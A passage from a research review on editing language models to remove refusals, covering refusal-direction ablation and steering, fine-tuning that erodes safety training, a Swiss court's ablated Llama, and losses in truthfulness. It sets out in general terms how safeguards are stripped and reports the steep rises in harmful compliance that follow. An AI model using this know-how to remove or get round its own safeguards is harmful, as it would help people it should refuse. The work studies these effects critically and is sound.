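The researchers then steered the models by adding a direction to the models' activations during text generation. The choice of direction hardly mattered. The researchers had balanced the test set so that Gemma, without steering, refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. With any one of the eleven directions added, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones.

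Joad and colleagues conclude that the refusal directions all act as a single control on how often a model refuses, while the choice of direction affects how it phrases the refusal. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along one direction replied that it was an AI and couldn't act in the real world. Steered along another, it said that it didn't understand the question, and along a third, it said that stealing is wrong.

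If the directions act alike, turning down the one for hate speech would also reduce refusals of requests about fraud and stalking, so a customer would be wrong to take distinct directions as proof that refusals in one domain can be relaxed separately. The steering result is weaker evidence that they act alike than it appears, because the directions have little room to differ when refusal is near 100%. At a lower steering strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless requests, depending on the direction.

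Relaxing a model means removing refusals rather than adding them, and the results for removal were less uniform. When the researchers erased a general safety direction in Gemma, refusals of hate-speech and crime requests fell to zero, but the model still declined 34% to 45% of the requests in each of the four categories that don't concern harm. The pattern was similar but less clear in the other two models. Refusing harmful requests and declining for other reasons therefore seem to be partly separate. This is little help to a defence ministry, which needs to remove some refusals of harmful requests while keeping others.

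Erasing a direction taken from a single kind of request usually removed few refusals in Gemma and Llama. On a test that mixed all eleven kinds, erasing Gemma's hate-speech direction made the model answer only 0.4% of the requests it had refused, or about one in 227. Joad and colleagues interpret such results as poor transfer between kinds. But an edit that worked only on hate speech would probably have changed more than one answer, so this edit seems more likely to have failed on hate speech too.

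When erasing a direction for a single kind of refusal did work, it also reduced other kinds. Erasing Qwen's crime direction removed 57% of its refusals on safety and policy grounds and 30% of its other refusals. In Llama the figures were 34% and 48%, so the edit removed a larger share of the other refusals than of the safety and policy ones.

Directions drawn from a broader mixture of requests removed far more refusals. According to the paper's main results, a direction sampled evenly across all eleven kinds removed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. Its appendix lists these figures for other broad samples instead, and reports averages of 35%, 38% and 46% for the evenly mixed direction. Both sets of figures suggest that the kinds of refusal share a component, but its size is uncertain.

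The researchers looked for that component with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of eleven kinds of request, they listed the 1,000 features in Gemma that best distinguished refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. At each of three depths in the model, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all eleven lists. The remaining features appeared on only some lists, and their labels included harassment and help with crime.

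On this view, refusal has a large shared core and a small part that varies with the subject, so a narrow edit would have to change only the small part. Some of the overlap may come from the design, because the researchers compared ten of the eleven kinds with the same pool of harmless requests. The feature labels, which a language model wrote, are also rough. The model labeled one feature as being about harmful public messages in one set of requests and about unsupported file types in another.

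The core refusal mechanism may also contain backup features. According to Joad and colleagues, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* found refusal features that stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier ones. An edit could then seem to remove the features behind refusals on one subject, but inactive ones could take over.

### One direction across languages

Refusal might divide by language as well as by subject. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 572 harmful requests translated from English into 13 other languages. Before any edit, models refused much less reliably in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

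Erasing the direction found with English requests raised compliance in every language and every model tested. Directions found with German, Chinese or Thai requests worked as well, and brought compliance near or above 90% in all the languages where the models had reliably refused. Adding a direction cut compliance to almost nothing in most languages. The researchers attribute the transfer across languages to the refusal directions being roughly parallel.

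The exception was Yoruba, where adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B lowered compliance only from about 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a direction transfers only between languages in which the model has learned to refuse.

Refusal is therefore not tied to particular words or scripts, which supports a general mechanism. An intelligence service that relaxed a model using English material should expect it to become more compliant in Russian and Arabic too, and any off-target effects to carry over. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether refusal is shared across subject areas, because it used translations of the same requests in every language, so the mix of harms never varied.

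### Recognising harm and refusing

The language experiment also helps explain why models refuse less in some languages, even if the refusal direction is the same in all of them. In English, activations for harmful and harmless requests form two clearly separate clusters, but in other languages the clusters are closer together. Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German on a standard measure of cluster separation, where higher means more separate. The harmful requests that the model did not refuse lay between the two clusters. In the other languages the model could still refuse, but it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones less sharply.

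Refusal seems to involve at least two steps. The model first represents a request as harmful, and then it produces a refusal. Wang and colleagues describe their study as an analysis of the second step, and they cite Zhao and others, who found that models encode harmfulness and refusal differently. Joad and colleagues cite two more studies that found a similar split using other methods.

Refusal may work like the alarm in a building with a smoke detector in every room and one shared siren. Cutting the siren's wire silences every room, while removing the kitchen detector silences only the kitchen. If so, erasing a model's refusal step would affect every subject. Relaxing refusals in only one domain would require changing what the model treats as harmful, so that it no longer groups a soldier's artillery question with a stalker's request but can still refuse either kind. Real models are probably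 less tidy, and none of these studies tested a relaxation of this sort.

The distinction also makes fine-tuning examples more ambiguous. Training a model on answered artillery questions could teach it that such questions are harmless, or it could weaken the model's tendency to refuse requests of any kind.

If an edit removes only the refusal step, the relaxed model may still represent a dangerous request as dangerous, and could in principle warn the user while answering. But if the direction it erases represents danger, as Arditi and colleagues think possible, the edit could make the model less able to tell a risky plan from a safe one.

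### When refusal overlaps with truthfulness

Erasing a direction can also weaken something that nobody meant to touch, if the two overlap. A small example in two dimensions shows how. Suppose that a model's activations at some point are x = (4, 3), that the refusal direction is r = (1, 0), and that a second direction, t = (0.6, 0.8), tracks truthfulness. Both r and t have length 1. The strength of the truthfulness signal is the dot product of x and t:

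x·t = (4 × 0.6) + (3 × 0.8) = 4.8

Ablation removes the part of x that lies along r, which leaves x' = (0, 3). The truthfulness signal is now:

x'·t = (0 × 0.6) + (3 × 0.8) = 2.4

Half of the signal has gone, although the edit never mentioned t. The general rule follows from the ablation formula:

x'·t = x·t − (r·x)(r·t)

Ablation reduces the truthfulness signal by the strength of the refusal signal in x multiplied by the overlap between the two directions, here 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. If the directions were at right angles, r·t would be 0 and the truthfulness signal would not change. The loss is also smaller when a request barely activates refusal. With x = (0.5, 3), the truthfulness signal would fall only from 2.7 to 2.4. If r·t were negative, ablation would strengthen the signal.

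The numbers are invented to illustrate overlap. In a real model, activations have thousands of dimensions, and a change in a signal's strength may not produce an equal change in the answers. A right angle between two directions would not guarantee safety either, because Wollschläger and colleagues found that such directions can still affect each other in later layers.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified truthfulness and refusal directions in the same model families and compared each direction before and after post-training. The truthfulness direction hardly changed, and a truthfulness classifier built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B worked about as well on the finished chat model. The refusal direction changed a great deal. Post-training could therefore alter how much the two directions overlap, so a developer can't assume that the overlap in one model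 will be the same in another. The paper didn't compare the two directions with each other, so it gives no value for their overlap, r·t.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating certain refusal directions removed refusals with a drop in TruthfulQA accuracy about 40% smaller than with the kind of direction Arditi and colleagues used. Some of the side effects of ablation therefore come from the particular edit rather than from removing refusal itself.

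### What the geometry can predict

High similarity between two directions is a reason to expect that editing one will affect the other. Gemma's directions for hate speech and help with crime have a similarity of 0.92. Erasing the hate-speech direction removes the part of the crime direction that lies along it, leaving a remainder about 40% as long as the original (√(1 − 0.92²) ≈ 0.4). On geometry alone, editing either direction should strongly affect the other, and the two edits should have similar effects.

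The hate-speech and crime directions point almost the same way, but erasing them had very different effects. With the crime direction erased, the model answered 14.1% of the requests it had refused on the mixed test, compared with almost none with the hate-speech direction erased. In the steering tests, directions that were far apart had nearly the same effect. Similarity between directions can identify pairs of subjects worth checking, but refusals in each subject still need to be counted after the edit.

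None of the five studies extracted a refusal direction from military questions, so they don't show whether refusals in defence work, such as those about artillery, lie close to refusals about stalking. The models are also small by current standards. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of 70 billion weights or more, where they think richer or more redundant internal structure might let the directions act independently.

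The geometry is least informative about fine-tuning and new post-training, which adjust many weights at once and need not follow any of these directions. Du and colleagues' results show how quickly further training can make a measured direction out of date. The finished Llama 3.1 8B refused 98% of harmful requests, and erasing its own refusal direction cut that to 1%. Erasing the direction measured in a version that had been through only supervised fine-tuning cut it to 36%, and erasing the one measured in the pretrained model cut it only to 95%.

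## How far refusals fall in domains nobody meant to relax

Geometry can suggest which subjects an edit might affect, but researchers have to count refusals to measure the actual effect. They usually relax a model, give it a set of harmful requests and compare its attack success rate with the original model's. Some removed refusals on purpose and then tested the model on other subjects. Others fine-tuned a model for an ordinary task, such as answering medical questions, and found that this had unintentionally weakened its refusals.

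### Ablation for a criminal court

The clearest example of a deliberate relaxation comes from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The Court publishes its rulings in German, French and Italian, so its staff often need passages translated or summarised. They know the languages well enough to check a draft, which makes translation and summary safer tasks for a language model than predicting a judgment. Staff can't leave out violent or sexual passages, so when a model refuses to process them, a clerk has to do the work by hand.

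Wuhrmann and colleagues built a test of 5,200 requests modelled on this work. They started with more than 15,000 rulings that the Court's criminal division had issued since 2000 and kept long paragraphs containing at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms, which left 648 extracts. Three language models compared the extracts in pairs for severity, and the researchers kept the 100 most severe, 89 of them about sexual offences or minors. They put each extract into German, French, Italian and English, then wrote 13 requests for each of the 400 resulting texts, six for translations and seven for summaries.

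The researchers selected extracts by severity, not by whether models refused them, so the test doesn't favour models similar to the ones that helped build it. But the test is much harder than a clerk's ordinary work, and the researchers warn against treating its refusal rates as failure rates at the Court.

They chose Llama 3.3 70B for the ablation because it refused requests and added warnings, and because legal users commonly run it. They tuned the edit to remove refusals while otherwise changing the model's output as little as possible. The table shows the results.

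| Test of Llama 3.3 70B | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of court requests | 6.8% | 0% |
| Warnings added to court work | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.3% | 80.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Compliance with harmful requests (HarmBench) | 14.5% | 55.5% |

The edit succeeded on the Court's own work. The judges' ratings of translation quality fell by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. The original model had sometimes left important details of an offence out of its summaries, and the ablated model kept them. An IT specialist at the Court who informally tried the ablated model also saw refusals suppressed, but noticed that its replies were wordier.

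Compliance on HarmBench rose by 41 percentage points, while completion of court tasks rose by about seven. The Court only needs a model to translate and summarise descriptions of crimes, whereas HarmBench tests whether a model will help commit harmful acts, so nearly all of the rise in HarmBench compliance is off-target.

The size of the rise depends on the edit. Wuhrmann and colleagues also tested a previously published ablated version of the same model, which complied with 82.5% of the HarmBench requests. Their own version complied with 55.5% and already refused no court work, so the extra 27 points could not have reduced court refusals any further. They call the rise tunable, but they report only these two versions, so they don't show whether an edit gentler than theirs could remove most court refusals with a much smaller rise.

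An edit might also have had a different effect on a model with firmer refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B complied with dangerous requests about biological weapons far more often than other Llama 3 models did, even with its safeguards intact.

Wuhrmann and colleagues defend the ablation on the grounds that the model stays on the Court's machines behind access controls, and they have not released the weights. That defence is reasonable for a court whose staff want translations, but it would be weaker for a platform with millions of users.

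### Cheaper remedies for the same refusals

The Court could also have used standing instructions, which don't change the model's weights. The researchers tried several on a sample of 500 requests, half of which had made Llama refuse or add a warning. The short one identifying the Court halved refusals. A longer one that explicitly authorised the model to reproduce violent and sexual material reduced refusals less and mainly suppressed warnings. The researchers ran each instruction only once and say that confirming the effects would take a larger analysis.

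An instruction of this kind can't cause lasting off-target effects, because deleting it restores the model's original behavior. The instruction could still make the model more compliant with other requests while in place. Wuhrmann and colleagues didn't run HarmBench with the instruction, so the size of that effect is unknown.

The odds of a refusal were also about 1.6 times higher for Llama and 2.6 times higher for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b when the instruction was in the language of the source text instead of the language of the translation. Clerks could therefore avoid some refusals by writing the instruction in the language of the translation. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of those into German.

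Switching to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which neither refused nor added a warning in the whole test, would have removed the problem. The researchers don't report its HarmBench score, so it may handle this material well or comply too readily in general. Either way, a customer should try other models before editing the one it has, since the need to relax refusals may be specific to one developer's training.

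### Compliance training that reached a new category

Ablation directly erases a refusal signal, so its effects unsurprisingly spread to other domains. The effects of fine-tuning on examples of compliance could in principle be more confined to the subjects in those examples. One early experiment tested this, but only in a limited way.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, trained Meta's model to answer harmful requests. They tested it on 783 questions in seven categories: hate, harassment, illegal activity, homicide and self-harm, misinformation, hacking, and a mixed group with many questions about biological and other weapons. The original model refused 744 (95%). The fine-tuned model refused five (0.6%), and its scores on two tests of general ability rose slightly.

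After the training, the researchers added an eighth category of test requests, copyright, with 103 requests such as one for the full text of a newspaper article. The training examples had included nothing on copyright. The model refused 1.9% of all 886 requests, or about 17. Five of those refusals were in the other seven categories, which leaves about 12 among the 103 copyright requests.

The model refused about 12% of requests about copyright, a category its training did not cover, compared with about 0.6% in the seven categories it was trained on. The relaxation seems to have spread widely but not completely. However, Lermen and colleagues don't give the original model's refusal rate on copyright, and they describe many of these requests as relatively benign, so the original model might have answered many of them too.

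The training covered almost every kind of harm, from racism to bioweapons. A model that learns to comply with all of these is unlikely to keep refusing copyright requests. A defence ministry's examples would cover far fewer subjects, so compliance could spread less to other domains.

### Refusals lost by accident

Refusals can also weaken when nobody wants to relax them, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), Qi and Zeng's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful replies on average. Other researchers found the same after training a Llama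 2 model on school mathematics problems.

Fraser and colleagues repeated the experiment on two newer small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, using versions of Alpaca and Dolly with the safety-related questions removed. They measured compliance with the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk. Compliance rose substantially for both models with both datasets. Further training on the same data either raised it more or left it at the higher level.

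In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on harmless data of three kinds (medical questions, school mathematics and general instructions) and tested each version on three sets of harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, with a version trained on just ten harmful examples for comparison.

| Training data | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench |
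|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 35.0 | 33.0 | 38.0 |
| School mathematics | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.0 |
| General instructions | 37.0 | 34.5 | 39.5 |
| Ten harmful examples | 70.5 | 69.0 | 75.0 |

These rates mean little without a starting point, and the only one Asif and Amiri give is 7%. It comes from a separate experiment that followed the same model through training, during which the rate rose steadily to 41%. The paper doesn't name the benchmark or training data for that experiment. If the unmodified model would have scored about 7% on all three tests, medical training added 26 to 31 percentage points.

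The three harmless datasets had almost the same effect, although they have little in common. If the medical data had taught the model a specific permission, such as "answer health questions frankly", its effect would probably differ from that of the mathematics data. The similarity suggests that fine-tuning disturbed refusal in general.

Asif and Amiri's measurements of the model's internal state fit this explanation. As training went on, harmful requests activated the model's original refusal directions less strongly, with a drop of about a third. The directions also shifted. When the researchers changed the training method to protect those directions, attack success stayed low, which supports their account.

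A defence customer's model can lose some of its refusals by accident before anyone deliberately relaxes them. If a ministry fine-tunes a model on its own manuals and then trains it to answer weapons questions, the effects of the two steps could combine, and a test run only at the end wouldn't separate them.

### Which harmless data does damage

Fine-tuning on ordinary data doesn't always weaken refusals. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama 3.1 8B on a cleaned version of Alpaca and found little change. A judge model rated each reply to a harmful request from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit harmful help. The average on AdvBench was 1.13 after training, compared with 1.01 for the untouched model in a related experiment.

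The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 examples and stopped fairly early, while Fraser and colleagues used more than 14,000 examples and made up to five passes through them. The tests also measured different things. SORRY-Bench includes requests for unqualified medical or legal advice, where a helpful reply counts as compliance but does limited harm. The share of requests a model answers can also rise sharply while the average severity of its answers rises only slightly.

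Wang and colleagues focused on harmless questions that the model wrongly refused, each paired with an ordinary helpful answer. Training on these examples raised the average rating on AdvBench to 2.82, and the ratings on two other tests rose to a similar level. Training on openly harmful examples did more damage, with a rating of 4.64. The pattern held in all three models they tested.

A matched experiment supports their explanation. They prepared four datasets with the same answers, differing only in how often the original model refused the questions: 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. After training, the average harmfulness ratings on AdvBench were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. The more refusals the training had to overturn, the more harmful the model's replies to other requests became, even though every answer in the training data was harmless.

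This matters for defence work because a customer that wants to cure over-refusal would naturally collect legitimate questions that the model refuses and train it to answer them. The dataset would contain nothing improper but would still have the property that did the damage. The customer also might not notice the change, because the fine-tuned Llama's ordinary behaviour gave no sign of it. The model refused 3.5% of 200 everyday instructions, against 3.0% before training.

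There are reasons to apply the result cautiously. The questions were general ones rewritten to provoke refusals, not real questions from soldiers or analysts. The models had between 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and the matched experiment used a single training run per dataset.

When the wrongly refused questions all shared an obvious surface feature, the model seemed to learn a narrow rule about that feature and kept most of its refusals elsewhere. In one closely matched pair of datasets that provoked refusals about equally often, the trained model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests when the data had such a feature and 69% when it didn't. Wang and colleagues treat the narrow rule as an exception that explains why some data does no damage. A customer who wants to contain a relaxation would want the model to learn this kind of rule, for instance one tied to a marker of a verified military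 user. However, nobody in this study tried it with a real subject area, and the rule would also apply to anyone who could copy the feature.

Fraser and colleagues got a compatible result with a different method. They had Llama 3.2 1B write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers. Afterward, the model complied with harmful requests only slightly more often than it had originally, and far less often than after training on the answers supplied with the two datasets. The fine-tuning procedure was the same in both cases, so the damage must have come mostly from the changes the model had to make to match the supplied answers. A customer's in-house documents will often differ considerably from what the model would write itself, which is why the customer trains on them.

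### How stable the measurements are

Most of these figures come from one training run and one test, and repeating either can change the result. Fraser and colleagues trained five versions of each model, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples and other chance elements of training. In the worst case, one version of Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% of the harmful requests and another with 82%. Scores also varied when they tested the same finished model five times, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

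Differences in method can be mistaken for real effects. Qi and colleagues reported slightly less harmful compliance after five passes through the training data than after one, while another group reported that it generally rose with more training. Fraser and colleagues warn that a researcher who has only one trained version of a model might reach the opposite conclusion from a researcher who has five.

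The nine-point gap between seeds is too small to explain the largest results, such as the 41-point rise at the Swiss court, where the researchers edited the model without a comparable training run. But customers will often care about much smaller changes. A ministry might accept a rise of two or three points in compliance with harassment requests but reject a rise of ten, and one training run with one test isn't enough to tell these apart reliably.

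Breaking results down by subject makes the problem worse, because each subject has fewer questions. If the model's replies behaved like independent coin tosses, the typical error in a measured compliance rate p on n requests would be

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the true refusal rate is 50%, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points across all 440 SORRY-Bench requests, but about 16 points within any one of its 44 categories, each of which has ten requests. A customer that wants to know whether refusals have fallen on stalking needs many more stalking requests than the general benchmarks contain.

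What counts as compliance also affects the result. In one test, Wang and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, and 94% of replies met that standard. Their judge gave the same model's replies an average of only 2.47 out of 5, so many of them must have been vague or fairly harmless. Fraser and colleagues found a similar gap when they rated the toxicity of replies to hate-speech requests. After training on Dolly, Llama answered far more requests than before, but the average toxicity of its replies barely changed. Mistral's replies became more toxic on average, and a few were extremely toxic.

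Asif and Amiri's figures need extra caution because two of their measures are inconsistent. On AdvBench, the version trained on medical questions refused 65% of requests, but 42% of its replies received the maximum or near-maximum rating for harm, so at least 7% would have to be both refusals and severely harmful. For their protected version, which had 96% refusals and 24% severely harmful replies, the overlap would have to be at least 20%. The steep rise in harmful replies after fine-tuning agrees with the findings of Fraser's group, but the exact percentages may not be reliable.

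### Whether these experiments test a scoped relaxation

People who think a relaxation can be confined can fairly reply that the researchers who reported the most dramatic numbers weren't trying to confine anything. Lermen and colleagues set out to remove refusals in every domain. The Swiss researchers had a narrow purpose but used a method that erases refusal in general, so the steep rise on HarmBench is roughly what one would expect. Neither experiment shows what would happen if someone tried to relax refusals on one subject and keep them on the rest.

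The Swiss case is still useful evidence of what happens in practice. The Court had a legitimate need, a well-defined task and researchers who measured the side effects, yet its model complied with most of the harmful requests in a standard test. A narrow purpose does not limit what the edit changes, so a customer using an off-the-shelf method should expect a similar result, whatever the reason for using it.

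The objection that researchers removed too many refusals has less force against the evidence on accidental erosion, because Asif and Amiri weren't removing refusals at all when they trained a model on medical questions. Any scoped relaxation that relies on fine-tuning has the same problem and also adds examples that overturn refusals, which Wang and colleagues found more damaging. The best counterargument is that these researchers did nothing to preserve refusals. Fraser and colleagues deliberately left safety questions out of their data, and a careful customer would include them.

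Most of the studies can't show in which subjects refusals fell. Wuhrmann and colleagues give one HarmBench total, although the benchmark has seven categories. Asif and Amiri report one figure per benchmark, as do Wang and colleagues, and each benchmark mixes many harms. Fraser and colleagues used a test with 44 categories but give their main results as totals and examine only hate speech more closely. A rise from 14.5% to 55.5% could mean that compliance rose by a similar amount in every subject, or that it jumped for fraud and hacking while models still refused requests about chemical weapons, and these two outcomes would call for different safeguards.

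Lermen and colleagues give results by category. At most two refusals remained in each of the seven trained categories, but this shows only that the training worked. Only the copyright requests test whether compliance spread to a new subject. A better test for defence would train a model to comply in one category and then count refusals in each of the others, with several training runs and enough questions in each category. Hadetskyi and colleagues came closer to this in their comparison of 24 models. They aimed their edits at a single subject and counted refusals in the rest, and few of the models lost refusals only where intended.

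## Effects on truthfulness and judgement

Refusal counts show which requests a relaxed model will answer, but not how well it answers them. A ministry that removes refusals also needs the model to stay accurate on its existing tasks. FitzGerald and colleagues measured both refusals and accuracy when they ablated EdgeRunner's own 20B military model, which had previously answered only 3.0% of the veterans' questions.

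### Side effects at different strengths of edit

The team produced 24 versions of the model, from barely edited to heavily edited. They tested each version on the veterans' questions, on ten tests of military knowledge in subjects such as combat medicine, logistics and the C-130 transport aircraft, and on seven general tests. The results form a dose-response curve, with the amount of editing as the dose. The table shows seven of the versions, and its last four columns give the relative change from the unedited model's score, in percent. MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge, and GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems.

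| Veterans' questions answered (%) | General harmful requests refused (%) | Military tests | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.6 | 87 | +0.3 | −3.0 | −6.9 | +1.1 |
| 50.2 | 72 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −10.7 | +1.0 |
| 69.5 | 57 | −2.0 | −2.2 | −13.0 | +0.3 |
| 79.6 | 49 | −4.8 | −4.8 | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| 88.2 | 40 | −7.1 | −4.7 | −15.8 | +0.8 |
| 93.1 | 10 | −14.3 | −7.8 | −17.3 | +0.8 |
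| 82.7 | 4 | −34.2 | −10.4 | −21.8 | −1.7 |

The version that answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions did 2.0% worse on the military tests, which seems a modest decline. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 13.0%, while its scores on the other six general tests changed by between −3.4% and +4.4%. School mathematics scores did not change significantly at any strength of edit.

The TruthfulQA score fell as soon as the model began to answer questions it used to refuse, while most of the damage to military knowledge came later, as the answer rate rose from about 80% into the 90s. One lightly edited version answered 2.9% of the veterans' questions and scored 1.2% above the original on TruthfulQA. The next version answered 29.6% and scored 6.9% below the original, but its scores on the military tests and MMLU-Pro were nearly the same as the previous version's.

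A mild enough edit seems to avoid side effects on military knowledge. In this model, though, every version that answered more than a tenth of the veterans' questions lost at least 6.9% on TruthfulQA. The heaviest edit answered fewer of the veterans' questions than several lighter ones did.

Losses on the military tests varied widely. In the version that answered 93.1% of the veterans' questions, the cybersecurity score fell by 4.0%, the C-130 score by 24.0% and the personnel score by 28.0%. The three largest losses were all on machine-written tests that no military expert had reviewed, so the variation may partly reflect the quality of the tests. The researchers also read cases that the original model got right and a heavily edited one got wrong, and found no major pattern. The edited model's reasoning was as long as the original's but was wrong more often.

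FitzGerald and colleagues calibrated the edit on general requests unrelated to military work, and it also reduced refusals of the harmful ones, from 95% in the most lightly edited version to 57% in the version that answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions. Military refusals fell faster, perhaps because the veterans' questions were legitimate and the model was already closer to answering them. The team did not separately test compliance with harmful requests outside the military domain. The calibration figures are a weak substitute because they measure only how often the model refused, not how harmful its replies were.

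### TruthfulQA scores in other models

The same loss appears in much older models. Arditi and colleagues tested the largest ablated model in each of the five model families they studied. The table compares the change in TruthfulQA accuracy with the change on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

| Model | TruthfulQA before (%) | TruthfulQA after (%) | Change in points | Relative change (%) | MMLU change in points |
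|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47.1 | 44.7 | −2.4 | −5.1 | +0.1 |
| Yi 34B | 55.4 | 51.9 | −3.5 | −6.3 | −1.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.8 | 51.8 | −1.0 | −1.9 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.8 | 59.5 | −2.3 | −3.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen 72B | 56.4 | 55.0 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.7 |

The relative losses are between 2% and 6%, smaller than EdgeRunner's. The two teams used different software to run the test and different methods to choose the edit, so differences between the models may not explain the gap. Both teams still found a loss. Wuhrmann and colleagues at the Swiss court also measured a loss of truthfulness, although they had tuned their edit on requests that their own model had refused.

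FitzGerald and colleagues also tested a publicly available ablated version of Google's Gemma 3 12B. It answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8%, and its TruthfulQA score fell by 17.1%. Unlike EdgeRunner's model, it also got much worse at other tasks. Its school mathematics score fell by 18.2%, and its score on a set of very hard science questions fell by 27.8%. People who ablate models usually check for damage by measuring how far the edited model's predictions on harmless text drift from the original's. For this model the drift was small, despite the large drops in its scores.

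*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four public ablation tools on models with between 7 and 15 billion parameters. Its results help to show how much the side effects depend on the edit, though it didn't use TruthfulQA. Three models had complete scores before and after editing with three of the tools. Their knowledge and common-sense scores moved by less than two points in every case, but changes in their school mathematics scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8.

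The largest loss was in Yi 1.5 9B, whose score dropped from 70.9% to 52.1% after Young edited it with the tool EdgeRunner used. It scored 72.4% when edited with a different tool. With the first tool, Mistral 7B barely changed and DeepSeek 7B lost about 4.5 points.

Young suggests that the mechanisms for refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap. If they did, any edit that removed Yi's refusals would probably make it worse at mathematics, and two of the three edits didn't. However, Young reports how many refusals remained for only one of the tools, so those two edits may have removed fewer. He ran each edit once and recommends that future comparisons match the tools on refusal rate. Until someone does that, the loss can't be fully attributed to either the overlap or the choice of tool.

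EdgeRunner's model kept its mathematical ability at every strength of edit, while Gemma 3 and Yi lost much of theirs. A defence customer therefore can't predict the side effects for its own model from results on other models.

### What a lower TruthfulQA score means

A model's TruthfulQA score could fall because the edit destroyed some of its knowledge, the model guesses more, or it is less likely to reject a popular falsehood. Each cause would affect a customer differently.

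Lost knowledge is the least likely of the three explanations after a light edit. Llama 3 70B lost 2.3 points on TruthfulQA and 0.1 on MMLU. EdgeRunner's model lost 13.0% on TruthfulQA and 2.2% on MMLU-Pro at the 69.5% step. An edit that erased facts would be unlikely to erase mainly those that correct popular myths. After the heaviest edits, which lowered MMLU-Pro scores by about a tenth, lost knowledge could explain part of the decline on TruthfulQA.

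More guessing is also hard to reconcile with the other scores. Suppose that a model answers a share s of multiple-choice questions correctly, that each question has k options, and that an edit makes the model guess at random on a share g of the questions. Its new score is:

s' = (1 − g)s + g/k

If the model started at 80% on four-option questions, a 13% relative loss would take it to 69.6%, and it would have to be guessing on about 19% of questions (g ≈ 0.19). If it also guessed that often on a four-option science test where it had scored 90%, it would lose about 14% there too. The score on the harder of the two grade-school science tests that FitzGerald and colleagues used fell by only 1.1%. These starting scores are invented, but other plausible ones lead to the same conclusion, that if the model guesses more, it does so mainly on questions about misconceptions.

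The remaining explanation is that the model still has the facts but rejects popular falsehoods less often. Arditi and colleagues lean towards something like this, pointing out that TruthfulQA has categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. Safety training may teach a model to be wary of conspiracy theories as well as to refuse to promote them, and an edit that removes the refusal could also weaken the wariness. EdgeRunner's data fits this explanation, since the TruthfulQA score dropped just as the model began to refuse less often. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which fine-tuning away a model's safeguards lowered its TruthfulQA score, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to ablation.

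A reply from an ablated Llama 3 70B is a counterexample to this explanation. When Arditi and colleagues asked the model for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it said that no such evidence exists and listed evidence that the Earth is round, so it still contradicted the user after losing its refusals. But this is a single reply about a very well-known falsehood, and the measured losses are small enough that a model could correct most false claims and still miss a few more than before.

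A customer could distinguish between these explanations by asking about the same fact in two ways. If an edited model answers a neutral question correctly but picks the popular myth when it is among the options, the model still has the knowledge. Lost knowledge would need more training on facts, but a developer might be able to prevent the loss of wariness by giving the model its own post-training, as FitzGerald and colleagues propose, and keeping the safety examples about misinformation. Whether this would preserve the TruthfulQA score is untested.

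### Decisions on a task with nothing to refuse

TruthfulQA tests answers to factual questions. Fafuła studied decisions, which are closer to what a staff officer might ask a model to help with. He chose weekly bets on Warsaw shares because their price movements are close to a coin toss. No model could do well through skill, so a consistent difference between two models would have to come from their inclinations.

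He compared Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with ablated versions of each, and gave all four models identical prompts. Each model made five decisions per share per week on 60 shares over 18 weeks, which came to 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. With each bet, the model had to state its confidence between 0 and 1 and write a sentence arguing against its own decision. The table shows how the ablated versions differed from the originals.

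| Measure | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
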